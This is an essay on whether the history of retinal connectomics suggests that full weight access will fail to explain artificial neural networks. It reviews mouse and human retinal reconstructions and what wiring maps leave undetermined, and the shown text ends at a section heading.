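# Disanalogies between retinal connectomes and full weight access in artificial networks

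## The argument from the retina to artificial networks

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which in a piece of nervous tissue. To make one, anatomists cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and follow the cells from one slice to the next. If they trace every neurite (a fine branch of a neuron) in the block of tissue, they have a dense reconstruction, although cells that extend beyond the block remain incomplete. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue that lines the back of the eye, suits this work because it is thin and neatly layered. Several teams have mapped patches of it, and one of the best known maps is a 2013 reconstruction of mouse retina. Much of what the retina does remains unexplained.

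Researchers can read every connection in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. Some people infer from the retina that the results will disappoint them, as the retinal maps did. Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on why the retina stayed unexplained. The maps may have lacked facts that matter, or even complete facts may not provide an explanation. An explanation here means a description of how a system produces its behaviour that is much shorter than the system and still predicts what it does.

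### Retinas and networks

All vertebrate retinas share a basic plan. *The Healthy and Diseased Retina Seen through Neuron–Glia Interactions* (Tempone, Borges-Martins and colleagues, 2024) describes it as three layers of cell bodies separated by two layers of synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. Photoreceptors (the rods and cones) fill the outer layer and turn light into electrical and chemical signals. Bipolar cells in the middle layer pass these signals to ganglion cells in the inner layer, whose long fibres leave the eye as the optic nerve. Horizontal cells and amacrine cells run crosswise to this path and mostly inhibit it. Partly because of them, different ganglion cells respond to different things, such as edges, colour contrasts and moving objects. These five classes divide further into types. *A standardized nomenclature for the rods and cones of the vertebrate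 retina* (Baden, Angueyra and colleagues, 2025) counts about 130 types in the mouse, including 15 of bipolar cell, about 63 of amacrine cell and 45 of ganglion cell, and describes the mouse catalogue as probably close to complete.

An artificial network consists of units that do simple arithmetic. A unit takes the outputs of other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule. In one common design the rule is to replace anything below zero with zero:

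a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and a is the unit's activation, the value it takes for a given input to the network. Each weight has a sign (a positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it) and a magnitude. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well, so its makers can have every number in it and still have little idea how it works. Below, full access means that a researcher can read every weight, record every activation on any chosen input, and change either at will.

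Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from these internal parts. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who did much to start the field, compares it in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* to reverse engineering a program from its compiled binary, the machine instructions without the programmer's names and comments. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the field a working vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle, often as a direction across many units. A circuit is a set of features and the weights joining them that together carry out an identifiable computation. The term "circuit" comes from neuroscience, where it has nearly the same meaning for cells and synapses.

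### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anatomists have densely mapped parts of the retina.
2. Much of the retina's function stayed open all the same.
3. Weights are to an artificial network what wiring is to the retina.

So having all the weights of a network will leave its function open too.

The claims about the retina are fairly well supported. *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest retinal map so far. It covers nearly a square millimetre from one mouse, at least ten times the area of any earlier map. The team expects it to contain about 100,000 neurons, of which people had checked and corrected more than 25,000 by the time of writing. Researchers have studied retinal circuits with electron microscopy for more than fifty years and have worked out, among other things, the wiring that lets some cells respond to motion in only one direction.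 Ströh and colleagues still judge that understanding of most retinal circuits "remains incomplete".

The reasons they give all concern the maps. The old volumes were too small to contain the larger cells whole. Some lacked the stain that makes synapses visible, and most came with no record of how the cells had responded to light. The new volume fixes much of this but still does not show gap junctions, the direct electrical couplings between many retinal cells. This explanation is not decisive, because people who have just built a bigger map have some interest in blaming the smaller ones. But it comes from the people closest to the work, and it suggests that the maps left out facts that affect what the retina does.

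The argument now depends mostly on the comparison between weights and wiring. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) rejects this comparison in a sentence or two, on the grounds that a connectome shows only which weights are not zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a bias b of −1. With both weights at 1, the unit responds only when both inputs are on. With both weights at 2, either input alone is enough. With weights of 2 and −2, the unit responds only when the first input is on and the second is off. A connectome would look the same in all three cases, with two lines running into one unit. In a real retina, a cell's class is a fair clue to whether it excites or inhibits, so anatomists can often guess the sign of a weight. Magnitudes are harder to infer, and in the example, changing both weights from 1 to 2 is enough to make the unit respond to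 either input alone.

### Olah's reply

Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages that researchers studying artificial networks have over neuroscientists. It opens with the disclaimer "I don't know anything much about actual neuroscience", so its statements about networks deserve more trust than its statements about brains.

The advantage most relevant to the argument is access to the weights. Neuroscientists work hard to map a connectome, and even if they succeed, they still do not know whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. In an artificial network, researchers can read all of this directly, along with the exact rule by which each unit computes its output. Olah concludes that researchers in principle have everything they need to reason through how the network works, and that with patience they can read algorithms from the weights.

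In an artificial network, researchers can also record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, often millions of images, without noise or synaptic fatigue, and can return later to the same unchanged units. In the retina, Ströh and colleagues matched light responses to only 377 of those roughly 100,000 cells. They found that some cell types responded differently in different patches of the tissue, probably because stimuli shown to one patch had already spilled light onto its neighbours.

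Researchers can also intervene. Neuroscientists can silence or trigger chosen neurons with light, a technique called optogenetics. In an artificial network, anyone can ablate a part, meaning remove or silence it to see what changes, by setting a number to zero. Olah mentions one team that removed trees and windows from generated pictures this way, and another that made a game-playing program blind to one enemy while it kept its other skills. A third team rebuilt a large piece of an image network from scratch and put it back in.

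Feature visualization is a related tool that addresses a problem familiar from both fields. A unit that responds to pictures of dogs may be responding to the head, an ear, the fur, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. To find out which, the researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise the unit's activation. Whatever appears in the result is there because it drove the unit, although the constraints that keep such images from turning into static also shape the result. Neuroscientists have tried the same method using a network as a model of the animal's neurons, but some of what appears in those images may drive only the model.

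Researchers can also all study the same artificial network. Every copy of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, contains the car detector that Olah's colleagues call unit 4c:447, so findings about it accumulate. No two mice share a neuron, and the mouse used for *Eyewire II* is dead and its retina has been sliced, so any later experiment on living cells must use a different mouse.

The remaining advantage is weight-tying, which forces many units to share one set of weights. Image networks commonly repeat the same unit at every position in the picture, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimates that this leaves about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, against some 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. The contrast is much weaker for the retina, which also repeats itself. By Baden and colleagues'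 count, the bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells that fill the *Eyewire II* volume should fall into roughly 120 types, and cells of one type spread across the tissue in a regular mosaic. These cells are not exact copies, because each has grown its own connections, so understanding one reveals less about its neighbours than it would in InceptionV1. But if the number of distinct parts determined how hard a system is to explain, the mouse retina should be easier to explain than the early layers of InceptionV1.

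### The rejoinder

Artificial networks are not well understood, which is surprising if full access is such an advantage. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, note how odd it is that researchers have access to every internal component of these models and still call them black boxes. Interpretability research has since had partial successes, including some with language models, but nobody can yet briefly explain how a large model does most of what it does.

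Voss and colleagues emphasize the value of having the weights, but they write that although every activation and weight is easy to observe, working out what the values represent is hard. A weight of 0.7 between two units means little until somebody knows what the two units respond to, and many units respond to several things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no shared property that they could find. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so that single units take part in several. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, and there is no way to consider them one at a time.

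Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that recording from brains has improved greatly over a decade, but that there is still no theory of how the recorded activity produces behaviour. They also report that biological neurons, like artificial ones, typically carry several concepts at once. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, describes mechanistic interpretability as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems. It predicts that the field will run into the problems neuroscience already has, because complex systems are hard to understand with those tools.

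So the reply and the rejoinder are both partly right. Settling the dispute requires a way to tell which differences matter, and listing more differences or more failures will not provide one.

### When a difference matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an analogical argument: a source S resembles a target T in certain respects, S has some further feature Q, therefore T has Q or something like it. Here S is the retina, T is an artificial network, and Q is having questions that remain open after complete mapping. Grading such arguments by adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences does not work. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes from this that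 congruent line segments do.

Disanalogies, or differences between two compared cases, can also be irrelevant to an argument. Olah's essay adds, as a bonus to its six advantages, that work on networks harms no animals, but this has no bearing on whether weights explain behaviour.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy fails if the target lacks an essential property of the source. For instance, scientists had modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, then found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that no property is essential in the abstract, because which properties matter depends on the inference one wants to draw. Paul Bartha's version meets this objection. He first asks how, in the source, the features the two cases share are connected to the further feature one wants to carry over, and then checks whether the target lacks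 anything on which that connection relied. The encyclopedia's example is the step from "the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter" to "the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface". To judge this step, one checks whether any part of the proof about rectangles lacks a counterpart in three dimensions, regardless of how much boxes resemble rectangles overall.

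Anyone who argues from the retina to artificial networks has to explain why dense mapping left the retina's function unresolved. If the maps fell short because they lacked signs, strengths, timing and electrical couplings, then full weight access removes the cause of the failure, and the argument does not carry over to artificial networks. If they fell short because the retina has many parts that each do several jobs at once, then access to the weights is a real difference but does not affect the argument. An intermediate possibility is that the retina's function stayed unresolved because experiments on it are slow, noisy and few. In that case, Olah's points about recording, intervening and sharing one specimen undermine the argument.

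A defender might make the much weaker claim that a complete record may disappoint you, not that it will. People often use analogies only to show that an idea is worth taking seriously, and that requires less proof. But the weaker claim must still pass Bartha's test. If missing facts were the only problem with the retina, its history gives no reason for even mild worry about a system with no missing facts.

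### Two ways for function to stay open

Much of the dispute comes from the phrase "left open", which covers two different conditions. Function is unfixed when the record does not determine how the system would respond. For example, a drawing of two lines running into one unit leaves function unfixed, because the same drawing fits units that behave differently. Function is unexplained when anyone can look up or compute the responses, but nobody has a short account of how they come about. A retinal connectome leaves function unfixed, and usually unexplained as well. A network's weights and computing rule together determine its response to every input, which can be found by running the program, but they may leave nearly everything unexplained.

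The argument from the retina is most persuasive to a reader who takes "open" to mean "unfixed" in the premise and "unexplained" in the conclusion.

A thought experiment helps to distinguish them. Imagine a perfect simulator of one mouse's retina. Given any film, it returns the exact pulses each ganglion cell in that retina would have sent down the optic nerve. It contains every cell and synapse, so a user can silence one amacrine cell or strengthen one connection and get the right output for the altered retina too. Its builders copied the tissue molecule by molecule without understanding how it works. They can run the film again, but they cannot explain why a certain ganglion cell goes quiet when the whole scene moves.

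Researchers with a perfect simulator of the retina would have the same access to it that anyone with a network's full weights has to the network, since a trained network is its own perfect simulator. Their progress over the following years would show how good a precedent the retina's history is for AI. If they quickly understood the circuits and could describe them briefly, then missing facts had been the obstacle, and the failure of the earlier retinal maps would hold no lesson for AI. If they were still baffled after decades of free and perfect experiments, the precedent would be a good one. Nobody has such a simulator, so the evidence has to come from partial versions of it.

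For some purposes, the simulator may be explanation enough. An engineer building an artificial retina for blind patients might want nothing else, but most scientists also want to understand the mechanism. Chirimuuta, a philosopher writing on network models of neurons, quotes the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who worries that his field has come to hope that the fanciest tools and sheer numbers will bring about "some epiphany". According to The Transmitter, a causal explanation must predict what a system does, even when somebody interferes with it, but prediction alone does not show what the mechanism is. The simulator passes every such test, yet its owners still cannot say what function the amacrine cells serve.

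The argument is bad, but its conclusion may still be true, because there are reasons unrelated to the retina to doubt that weights will yield explanations. The Transmitter cites a result that, in the worst case, the number of ablations needed for a comprehensive understanding of circuits in an artificial network grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Fifty neurons have more than 10¹⁵ subsets that researchers might silence. This limit applies even with full access, though trained networks may be easier to understand than the worst case. Olah and colleagues expected a mess when they first looked at the connections in InceptionV1, but they found curve detectors whose workings they could read from the weights and then rebuild by hand. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

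## What dense retinal reconstructions recorded and what they left open

The dense reconstruction in *Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina* (Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues, 2013) began with a block of tissue measuring 132 by 114 by 80 micrometres, each side not much longer than a human hair is wide. The block included part of the inner plexiform layer, the inner of the retina's two layers of synapses, where bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells connect. An electron microscope photographed the block's exposed face, a diamond knife inside the microscope shaved off about 25 nanometres, and the cycle repeated 3,200 times.

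Outlining every cell by hand would have cost about $10 million, so the team divided the work. More than 224 trained students traced only the centre line of each branch, with several students following each cell, and this took over 20,000 hours. Meanwhile an artificial network learned to find the boundaries between cells, and software used its output to fill out the traced lines into solid shapes. (The paper's supplement includes that network's weights, which makes it the one network in the study that readers can inspect in full.)

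The reconstruction produced 950 neurons. The team set aside 110 that resembled no other cell or had no sensible shape. A program then searched the remaining 840 for every place where two cells touched, and found 579,724 contacts. The team estimated that about six tracing errors remained in each bipolar cell, nine in each ganglion cell and twelve in each amacrine cell.

The stain darkened the outlines of cells and left their insides blank, which made branches easier for both students and software to follow. But anatomists recognize a synapse by structures inside the cell, such as the small packets of transmitter on the sending side, and this stain did not show them. So Helmstaedter and colleagues measured the area over which two cells touch, more than half a million times.

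### From contacts to synapses

Two cells can touch without forming a synapse. To estimate how often touching cells share one, the team took a second piece of retina with a conventional stain and measured 30 contacts that were synapses and 63 that were not. The synaptic contacts tended to be larger. The team calculated from these sizes that a bipolar cell and a ganglion cell that touch over a total of 0.08 square micrometres have an even chance of sharing at least one synapse. At one square micrometre, the chance is 95%.

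One example concerns the W3 cell, a ganglion cell that responds to small moving objects. The block contained three cells of a subtype called W3a and 38 bipolar cells from a group that touches them heavily. The two groups made 1,358 contacts with each other. A simulation based on the measured sizes gave a median of 483 synapses, or about 13 per bipolar cell and 161 per ganglion cell, and 90% of its runs gave between 278 and 705.

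Between a fifth and a half of the contacts are synapses, and nobody can say which ones. The connection itself is hardly in doubt, since so many contacts are very unlikely to all be accidents. Its strength is less clear, because the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about two and a half, and how strongly each synapse acts depends on molecules that the images do not show.

The map also leaves out the direction of most connections. Ganglion cells only receive input in this layer, so any connection between a bipolar cell and a ganglion cell must run from the bipolar cell to the ganglion cell. But when two amacrine cells touch, either or both could be sending. This ambiguity affects much of the map. Starburst amacrine cells, which are central to the retina's best understood circuit, share 21 to 27% of their contact area with one another.

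The 2013 map gives only a probability that a weight is not zero, and often does not show which of the two cells the weight belongs to. It therefore provides less than Voss and colleagues described, which was a connectome that shows only which weights are not zero. The map is reliable about zero weights between cells that never touch, because those cells have no synapse.

### What the map delivered

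Reliable evidence that two cell types do not touch was useful because anatomists had often assumed that neurites running through the same space connect. This assumption let them guess at wiring from images too coarse to show contacts. Helmstaedter and colleagues found pairs of cell types whose branches mingle extensively but hardly touch. For instance, direction-selective ganglion cells make almost no contact with one type of bipolar cell that branches all around them. Retinal wiring is more specific than the cells' positions suggest, so contacts have to be observed directly.

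The team also found seven bipolar cells that fitted none of the ten types then known in the mouse, and named the new type XBC. Large genetic surveys had missed it, whereas a map that includes every bipolar cell in a block is much less likely to miss a rare type. Wiring also helped the team sort cells that look alike. Some type 5 bipolar cells made more contact with one kind of ganglion cell, and some with another. The team separated out 22 of them on that basis and found that they covered the tissue in the regular pattern expected of a true type. The map did not reveal what the XBC does, though the team speculated that it helps the eye adjust to changes in brightness.

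The team proposed a mechanism to explain earlier recordings in which W3 cells responded much more vigorously when a small spot darkened than when it brightened. In the map, an amacrine type that gets most of its bipolar contacts from cells excited by brightening also makes heavy contact with W3 cells. If this amacrine type is inhibitory, as most are, a brightening spot would both excite the W3 cell and inhibit it through the amacrine cell. The team saw no matching inhibitory pathway for darkening. This account is sensible, but it explains a response that physiologists had already found, and it assumes that the amacrine cell is inhibitory, which the map does not show.

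Later work on the same ganglion cell shows why the assumption matters. Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015), in *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion and provides feature-selective input*, recorded from VGluT3 amacrine cells, which respond to moving objects and excite ganglion cells. Jo, Deniz and colleagues (2023), in *Modular interneuron circuits control motion sensitivity in the mouse retina*, attributed the W3 cell's sensitivity to moving objects to VGluT3 cells and one other amacrine type. They also used genetic tools to activate or silence a third amacrine type. It inhibits a ganglion cell that does not single out moving objects, and it makes no synapses with the W3 cell, which does. Ganglion cells that branch at similar depths in the retina often differ in this way, although depth alone would suggest that they behave alike.

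The 2013 paper's boldest claim is a prediction that a ganglion cell called gc31-56 is sensitive to motion and perhaps to direction. (The numbers give the depth range, in percent, of the middle half of its branches within the layer.) Nobody had linked this cell to any known mouse cell. The team based the prediction on its strong contact with both kinds of starburst cell, though direction-selective ganglion cells have stronger contact with them. The team was also puzzled that the cell's branches are spread evenly between the parts of the layer that handle brightening and darkening, yet it shares about twice as much contact area with bipolar cells from the brightening side.

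This is the map's clearest prediction about function, and after thirteen years it appears to be neither confirmed nor refuted. No test of it seems to have appeared under the cell's name. Somebody may have recorded from the same type under a different name, since laboratories often name ganglion cells after their responses or after the mouse strain in which they fluoresce. Ströh and colleagues matched the light responses of 224 ganglion cells to reconstructed shapes, and a few of those cells could be of this type.

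### How the retina detects direction

The greatest success of retinal mapping came two years before the 2013 paper, from three members of the same team. Some ganglion cells respond strongly when an image moves in one direction, their preferred direction, and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way, the null direction. Physiologists had discovered these cells in the 1960s and had since learned from recordings that starburst amacrine cells inhibit them, and that the inhibition is stronger from starburst cells on the side where null-direction motion arrives. They did not know whether starburst cells on that side make more synapses or just stronger ones.

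In *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011) recorded cell activity before reconstructing the tissue. They could count synapses in a reconstruction, but they couldn't tell which direction of motion each ganglion cell preferred, because cells with different preferences have the same shape. They loaded a living mouse retina with a dye whose glow changes when a cell is active, showed it bars moving in eight directions and monitored 634 cell bodies. Twenty-five of these belonged to direction-selective cells of the kind they wanted, each preferring one of four directions at right angles. They then fixed the tissue, imaged it in an electron microscope and used the blood vessels as landmarks to find the same cells again.

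They traced six of the direction-selective ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells. The branches of the two types came close together at 9,260 places. At 2,650 of these, a thin stretch of starburst branch only brushed past the ganglion cell. At 831, a swelling on the starburst branch wrapped around the ganglion cell's branch, and the team counted these contacts as synapses. As in the 2013 work, the stain hid the synapses themselves, so the team checked this rule on conventionally stained tissue. All 43 wrapped contacts they examined there were synapses, and they saw no sign of a synapse where the cells only brushed past each other.

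Starburst cells on the null side made 524 of the synapses and those on the preferred side made 41. So the stronger inhibition comes at least partly from a larger number of synapses.

The branches of a starburst cell spread out from its body, and earlier recordings had shown that each branch responds best to motion from the body towards the tip. A branch that points west is therefore most active when something moves west. Briggman and colleagues found that such a branch mostly contacts ganglion cells that respond best to eastward motion. The branch silences these cells when the image moves west but is nearly quiet when the image moves east, so they can fire. On average, the branches pointed 165 degrees away from the preferred direction of the ganglion cell they contacted, where exact opposition would be 180.

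The direction of the spoke also mattered independently of its cell's position. When a starburst cell lay off to one side of a ganglion cell, about three quarters of its synapses onto the ganglion cell came from spokes that pointed closer to the null direction than the line between the two cell bodies did. A table of which cell connects to which would omit this, because a starburst cell behaves more like a set of separate units, one for each spoke. Researchers have to discover such units in the retina, a step that artificial networks don't require.

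The team had no recordings from the conventionally stained sample, so it gives an idea of how much of this anatomy alone could reveal. There too, the starburst spokes on a given ganglion cell mostly pointed the same way. Someone with only that sample would have seen the pattern in the wiring but could not have told which direction the cell preferred, or even that it responded to motion. The team also assumed that the synapses inhibit, based on earlier recordings from connected pairs and on drugs that block the transmitter GABA. Starburst cells release a second transmitter, acetylcholine, which excites, and its role in this circuit was still unclear.

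Once recordings had established the rule, though, researchers could use it to interpret anatomy. *Retinal Connectomics* (Sigulinsky, Pfeiffer and Jones, 2024) reports that researchers have since identified a likely direction-selective ganglion cell in monkeys by following starburst cells to the cells they contact. The prediction about gc31-56 is based on the same kind of reasoning.

### Why starburst spokes prefer outward motion

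This account relies on the spokes' direction preference but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is a difference in timing between inputs. Suppose the signal from an input near the cell body arrives after a 50-millisecond delay, while the signal from an input near the spoke's tip arrives at once. A spot of light moving outward reaches the tip input 50 milliseconds after the one near the cell body, so the two signals arrive together and add up. A spot moving inward reaches the tip input first and takes 50 milliseconds to get to the delayed one. The second signal therefore arrives 100 milliseconds after the first, which has faded by then.

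*Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (2014) presents evidence for such an arrangement. Volunteers in the online project EyeWire helped trace starburst and bipolar cells in the volume that Briggman and colleagues had imaged. One bipolar type mostly touched the spokes near the cell body, and another mostly touched them further out. Earlier work had shown that the near type responds later. Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, then found a similar arrangement on the other kind of starburst cell, which responds to brightening. Both studies inferred connections from contact area. *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* (Sawant, Saha and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a later reconstruction with visible synapses, which also identified bipolar types that supply different parts of the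 spokes.

The 2013 map by Helmstaedter and colleagues already contained part of the evidence. It showed that starburst cells touch type 7 bipolar cells, which direction-selective ganglion cells barely touch. But percentages of contact area give no reason to suspect a delay. The explanation required both the position of the contacts along the starburst dendrite and the timing of each bipolar type, and a reconstruction can supply only the position.

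Researchers still dispute how much the delay contributes. A spoke's own shape can also make it favour outward motion, even if all its inputs respond at the same speed. In the simulations in *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity*, differently timed inputs helped more with large, slow-moving stimuli, while the spoke's shape was nearly at its most effective at about 2,000 micrometres per second across the retina. That speed corresponds to an object crossing 10 degrees of a macaque's view each second, but 66 degrees of a mouse's, because the mouse's eye is much smaller. Two animals with very similar starburst cells may therefore depend on different mechanisms to detect the direction of motion.

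Bipolar cells may also do more than relay signals. *Center-surround interactions underlie bipolar cell motion sensitivity in the mouse retina* (Strauss, Korympidou and colleagues, 2022) measured their output directly and found that most types respond best near the place where a small object starts to move. If so, starburst cells may get some of their direction preference from bipolar cells.

Researchers have a similar disagreement about a second group of direction-selective ganglion cells, which respond only to brightening and help to steady the gaze. In *Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity*, Matsumoto, Briggman and Yonehara (2019) combined recordings, imaging and reconstruction, and found that these cells receive excitation with different timing at different places along the preferred axis. They proposed that this helps tune the cells to speed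 as well as direction. Sigulinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 study, also with reconstructions, that attributes more of the cells' preference for slow motion to inhibition from VGluT3 cells, which also excite other ganglion cells.

Both sides in these disputes agree on most of the wiring but disagree about how much each connection contributes under different conditions. Contact areas do not settle this, so the function is still partly undetermined.

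The work on direction selectivity supports the view that the retina was hard to understand mainly because facts were missing. Once one team had both the responses and the wiring of the same cells, a short explanation followed: starburst spokes inhibit the ganglion cells that prefer the opposite direction. I would not rely heavily on this case if it were the only evidence, because the circuit was unusually easy to explain. Its behaviour is simple to state, and physiologists had studied it for almost half a century. Helmstaedter and colleagues wrote in 2013 that retinal computations had been plausibly explained in only a few cases, and direction selectivity was the one they named.

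### No complete map

No complete wiring diagram of a retina exists, so none of this work started from one. Sigulinsky and colleagues state that after 150 years of anatomy and recording "we still lack a complete wiring diagram". For example, they say that nobody could list all the places where current injected into a single rod synapse would end up.

The 2013 block had about a hundredth the area of the one that Ströh and colleagues imaged. Every ganglion cell and many of the amacrine cells had branches that ran off its edge, and the team assumed they had missed many of the larger types. They sorted their ganglion cells into 12 types, while Baden and colleagues count 45 in the mouse in their 2025 nomenclature paper. The students started from cell bodies, so they did not trace branches that entered from cells outside the block.

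Imaging a block is also only the first step in mapping it. Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring the retinal connectome*, imaged a column of rabbit retina a quarter of a millimetre across, at a resolution of about two nanometres, which is fine enough to show every synapse and most gap junctions. The imaging took five months. By publication the team had made 300,000 annotations, and they expected to need more than a million, over many years. They had already found 17 kinds of signalling in the circuit of one well-studied amacrine cell, the AII. Later work, according to Sigulinsky and colleagues, raised the number of cell classes the AII connects with to at least 28. Anderson and colleagues also concluded that neighbouring cells so often lack a synapse that connections can be identified only by seeing the synapses themselves, which is a problem for maps that infer connections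 from contact area.

*Eyewire II* is large enough for all but the very widest amacrine cells, and its synapses are visible, but it is unfinished. By mid-2026 its contributors had checked about 90% of the expected ganglion cells but only 29% of the amacrine cells and 16% of the bipolar cells. Software had located about 6.5 million synaptic ribbons, the structures that mark the output synapses of bipolar cells. The search for conventional synapses, which include those of most amacrine cells, was still under way, so the map still lacked much of the inhibitory wiring. The team had imaged about half of the slices they had cut, and the imaged slices include only small portions of the outer synaptic layer, where the photoreceptors connect.

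The most complete map of a retinal circuit may turn out to be of the human fovea, the small pit that provides sharp central vision. Its circuits are packed so tightly that a small block of tissue can hold most of them from input to output. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* (Kim, Packer and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft map of a block about 180 micrometres wide, with 3,008 identified cells and about 368,000 synapses. More than 95% of its ganglion cells belong to only three pathways to the brain, far fewer pathways than in the mouse.

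Software found most of these synapses, and its accuracy depends on the type of synapse. Of the connections it reported, 89% were real for the bipolar cells that Kim and colleagues checked by hand, compared with 76% for the conventional synapses of two AII amacrine cells. The team calls the map a first draft and has opened it to outside correction.

It also shows, unexpectedly, that cones that detect blue light touch neighbouring red- and green-sensitive cones about as often as those cones touch one another, at spots where gap junctions form. In monkeys such contacts are rare or absent, perhaps because keeping the blue signal separate helps colour vision. Kim and colleagues expect the human arrangement to change which colours the blue cones' output responds to. They leave the size of that change, which depends on how readily current passes through the junctions, to future modelling.

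## The sign, strength and timing of a connection

A wiring diagram shows which cells connect. To work out how one of those cells will respond, a researcher also needs to know whether each input excites or inhibits, how strongly, and after what delay. It matters too how quickly the cell reacts, how its output depends on its total input, whether current leaks in from neighbouring cells, and which chemicals are altering any of this at the time. A simplified equation for one neuron has a place for nearly all of these facts:

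τ dv/dt = −v + Σⱼ cⱼ sⱼ wⱼ rⱼ(t − dⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ (vₖ − v)

r = f(v)

v is the cell's voltage, measured from its resting level, and r is its output, such as the rate at which it releases transmitter. The first sum is the total signal arriving at synapses. The second is the total current through gap junctions, which tends to even out the voltages of the cells they join. The −v term returns the voltage to rest when the cell's inputs stop.

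| Term | Meaning | What electron microscopy provides |
|---|---|---|
| cⱼ | 1 if cell j has a synapse onto this cell, otherwise 0 | The answer, if the stain reveals synapses |
| sⱼ | Sign: +1 excites, −1 inhibits | Hints from the cell's type and the shape of the contact |
| wⱼ | Strength of the connection | Hints from the number and size of synapses |
| dⱼ, τ | Delay of the signal; time constant (how slowly the cell reacts) | Weak hints from the length and thickness of branches |
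| gₖ | Strength of electrical coupling to cell k | The junctions, at fine resolution, but not whether they are open |
| f | Response curve | Nothing |
| Modulators | Chemicals that change w, g, τ or f | Sometimes the cells that release them, but not their effect |

A connectome can give quite good hints about the strength of a connection. In *The AII amacrine cell connectome*, Marc, Anderson and colleagues (2014) reconstructed five neighbouring AII cells, which carry signals from the rods into the cone pathways. Each AII cell received input from 9 to 17 rod bipolar cells, but the number of synapses hardly varied, at about 76 per cell. This regularity suggests that the number of synapses affects how the cell works. However, converting a synapse count into a voltage depends on receptors that the images do not show.

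Electrical coupling is harder to judge, because seeing a gap junction does not show whether current can pass through it. *Connectivity map of bipolar cells and photoreceptors in the mouse retina* (Behrens, Schubert and colleagues, 2016) notes that it is unclear whether the junctions between AII cells and certain bipolar cells are open or closed in daylight. Each AII cell also receives four to six large synapses from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that can change how strongly retinal cells are coupled. A map can include those synapses, but it cannot show how much dopamine was present at a given moment or what effect it had.

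Anatomists had known the AII cell's main connections since the 1970s. These connections broadly predicted some of the cell's responses, but Marc and colleagues wrote that "no complete model emerges from these anatomical data".

### One transmitter, two signs

At the retina's first synapse, for example, the wiring does not determine the sign of a connection. Cones release the transmitter glutamate steadily in the dark and less of it in the light. Each cone contacts about twelve cone bipolar cells, some OFF and some ON. The glutamate receptors on OFF cells are ion channels. Glutamate opens them, positive ions flow in, and the cell becomes more active, so OFF cells are most active in the dark. ON cells have a different receptor, mGluR6, which sets off reactions that close channels. Glutamate therefore keeps these cells quiet, and they become active when the cone releases less of it in the light.

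ON and OFF cells get the same chemical from the same cone. In the equation, s is +1 for the OFF cell and −1 for the ON cell solely because their receptors differ.

Anatomy offers some clues to a connection's sign. ON bipolar cells usually push the tips of their branches a few hundred nanometres into the cone's terminal (an invaginating contact), while OFF cells touch its underside (a basal contact). Behrens and colleagues tested this rule in the volume published by Helmstaedter and colleagues in 2013. The stain in that volume does not show synapses, but cone terminals are so uniform that most contacts can be identified by their shape and position. In a sample of ordinary ON cells, 71 of 81 contacts were invaginating.

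The exception was type X, the bipolar cell that Helmstaedter and colleagues had discovered. Only 3 of its 19 contacts were invaginating. The other 16, which may not all be working synapses, looked like those of an OFF cell. Anyone who relied on the shape of the contacts would have got the cell's sign wrong. Its axon ends at a depth typical of ON cells, and recordings and its production of mGluR6 also suggest that it is an ON cell. The rule has exceptions in primates as well. Near the centre of gaze, one class of ON cell occupies almost all the places inside the cone terminals, so other ON cells make basal contacts.

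Marc and colleagues determined sign more reliably by collecting chemical data along with the images. They set aside slices at regular intervals through their volume and treated them with antibodies to glycine, GABA, glutamate and other small molecules, which identified the likely transmitter of every neuron. This would still not have distinguished an ON cell from an OFF cell, since the transmitter is glutamate in both cases. Sigulinsky and colleagues describe a connectome as a framework to which data about genes and electrical responses can be added. Such data are needed because the transmitter does not always determine a connection's sign.

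### A circuit with two inputs

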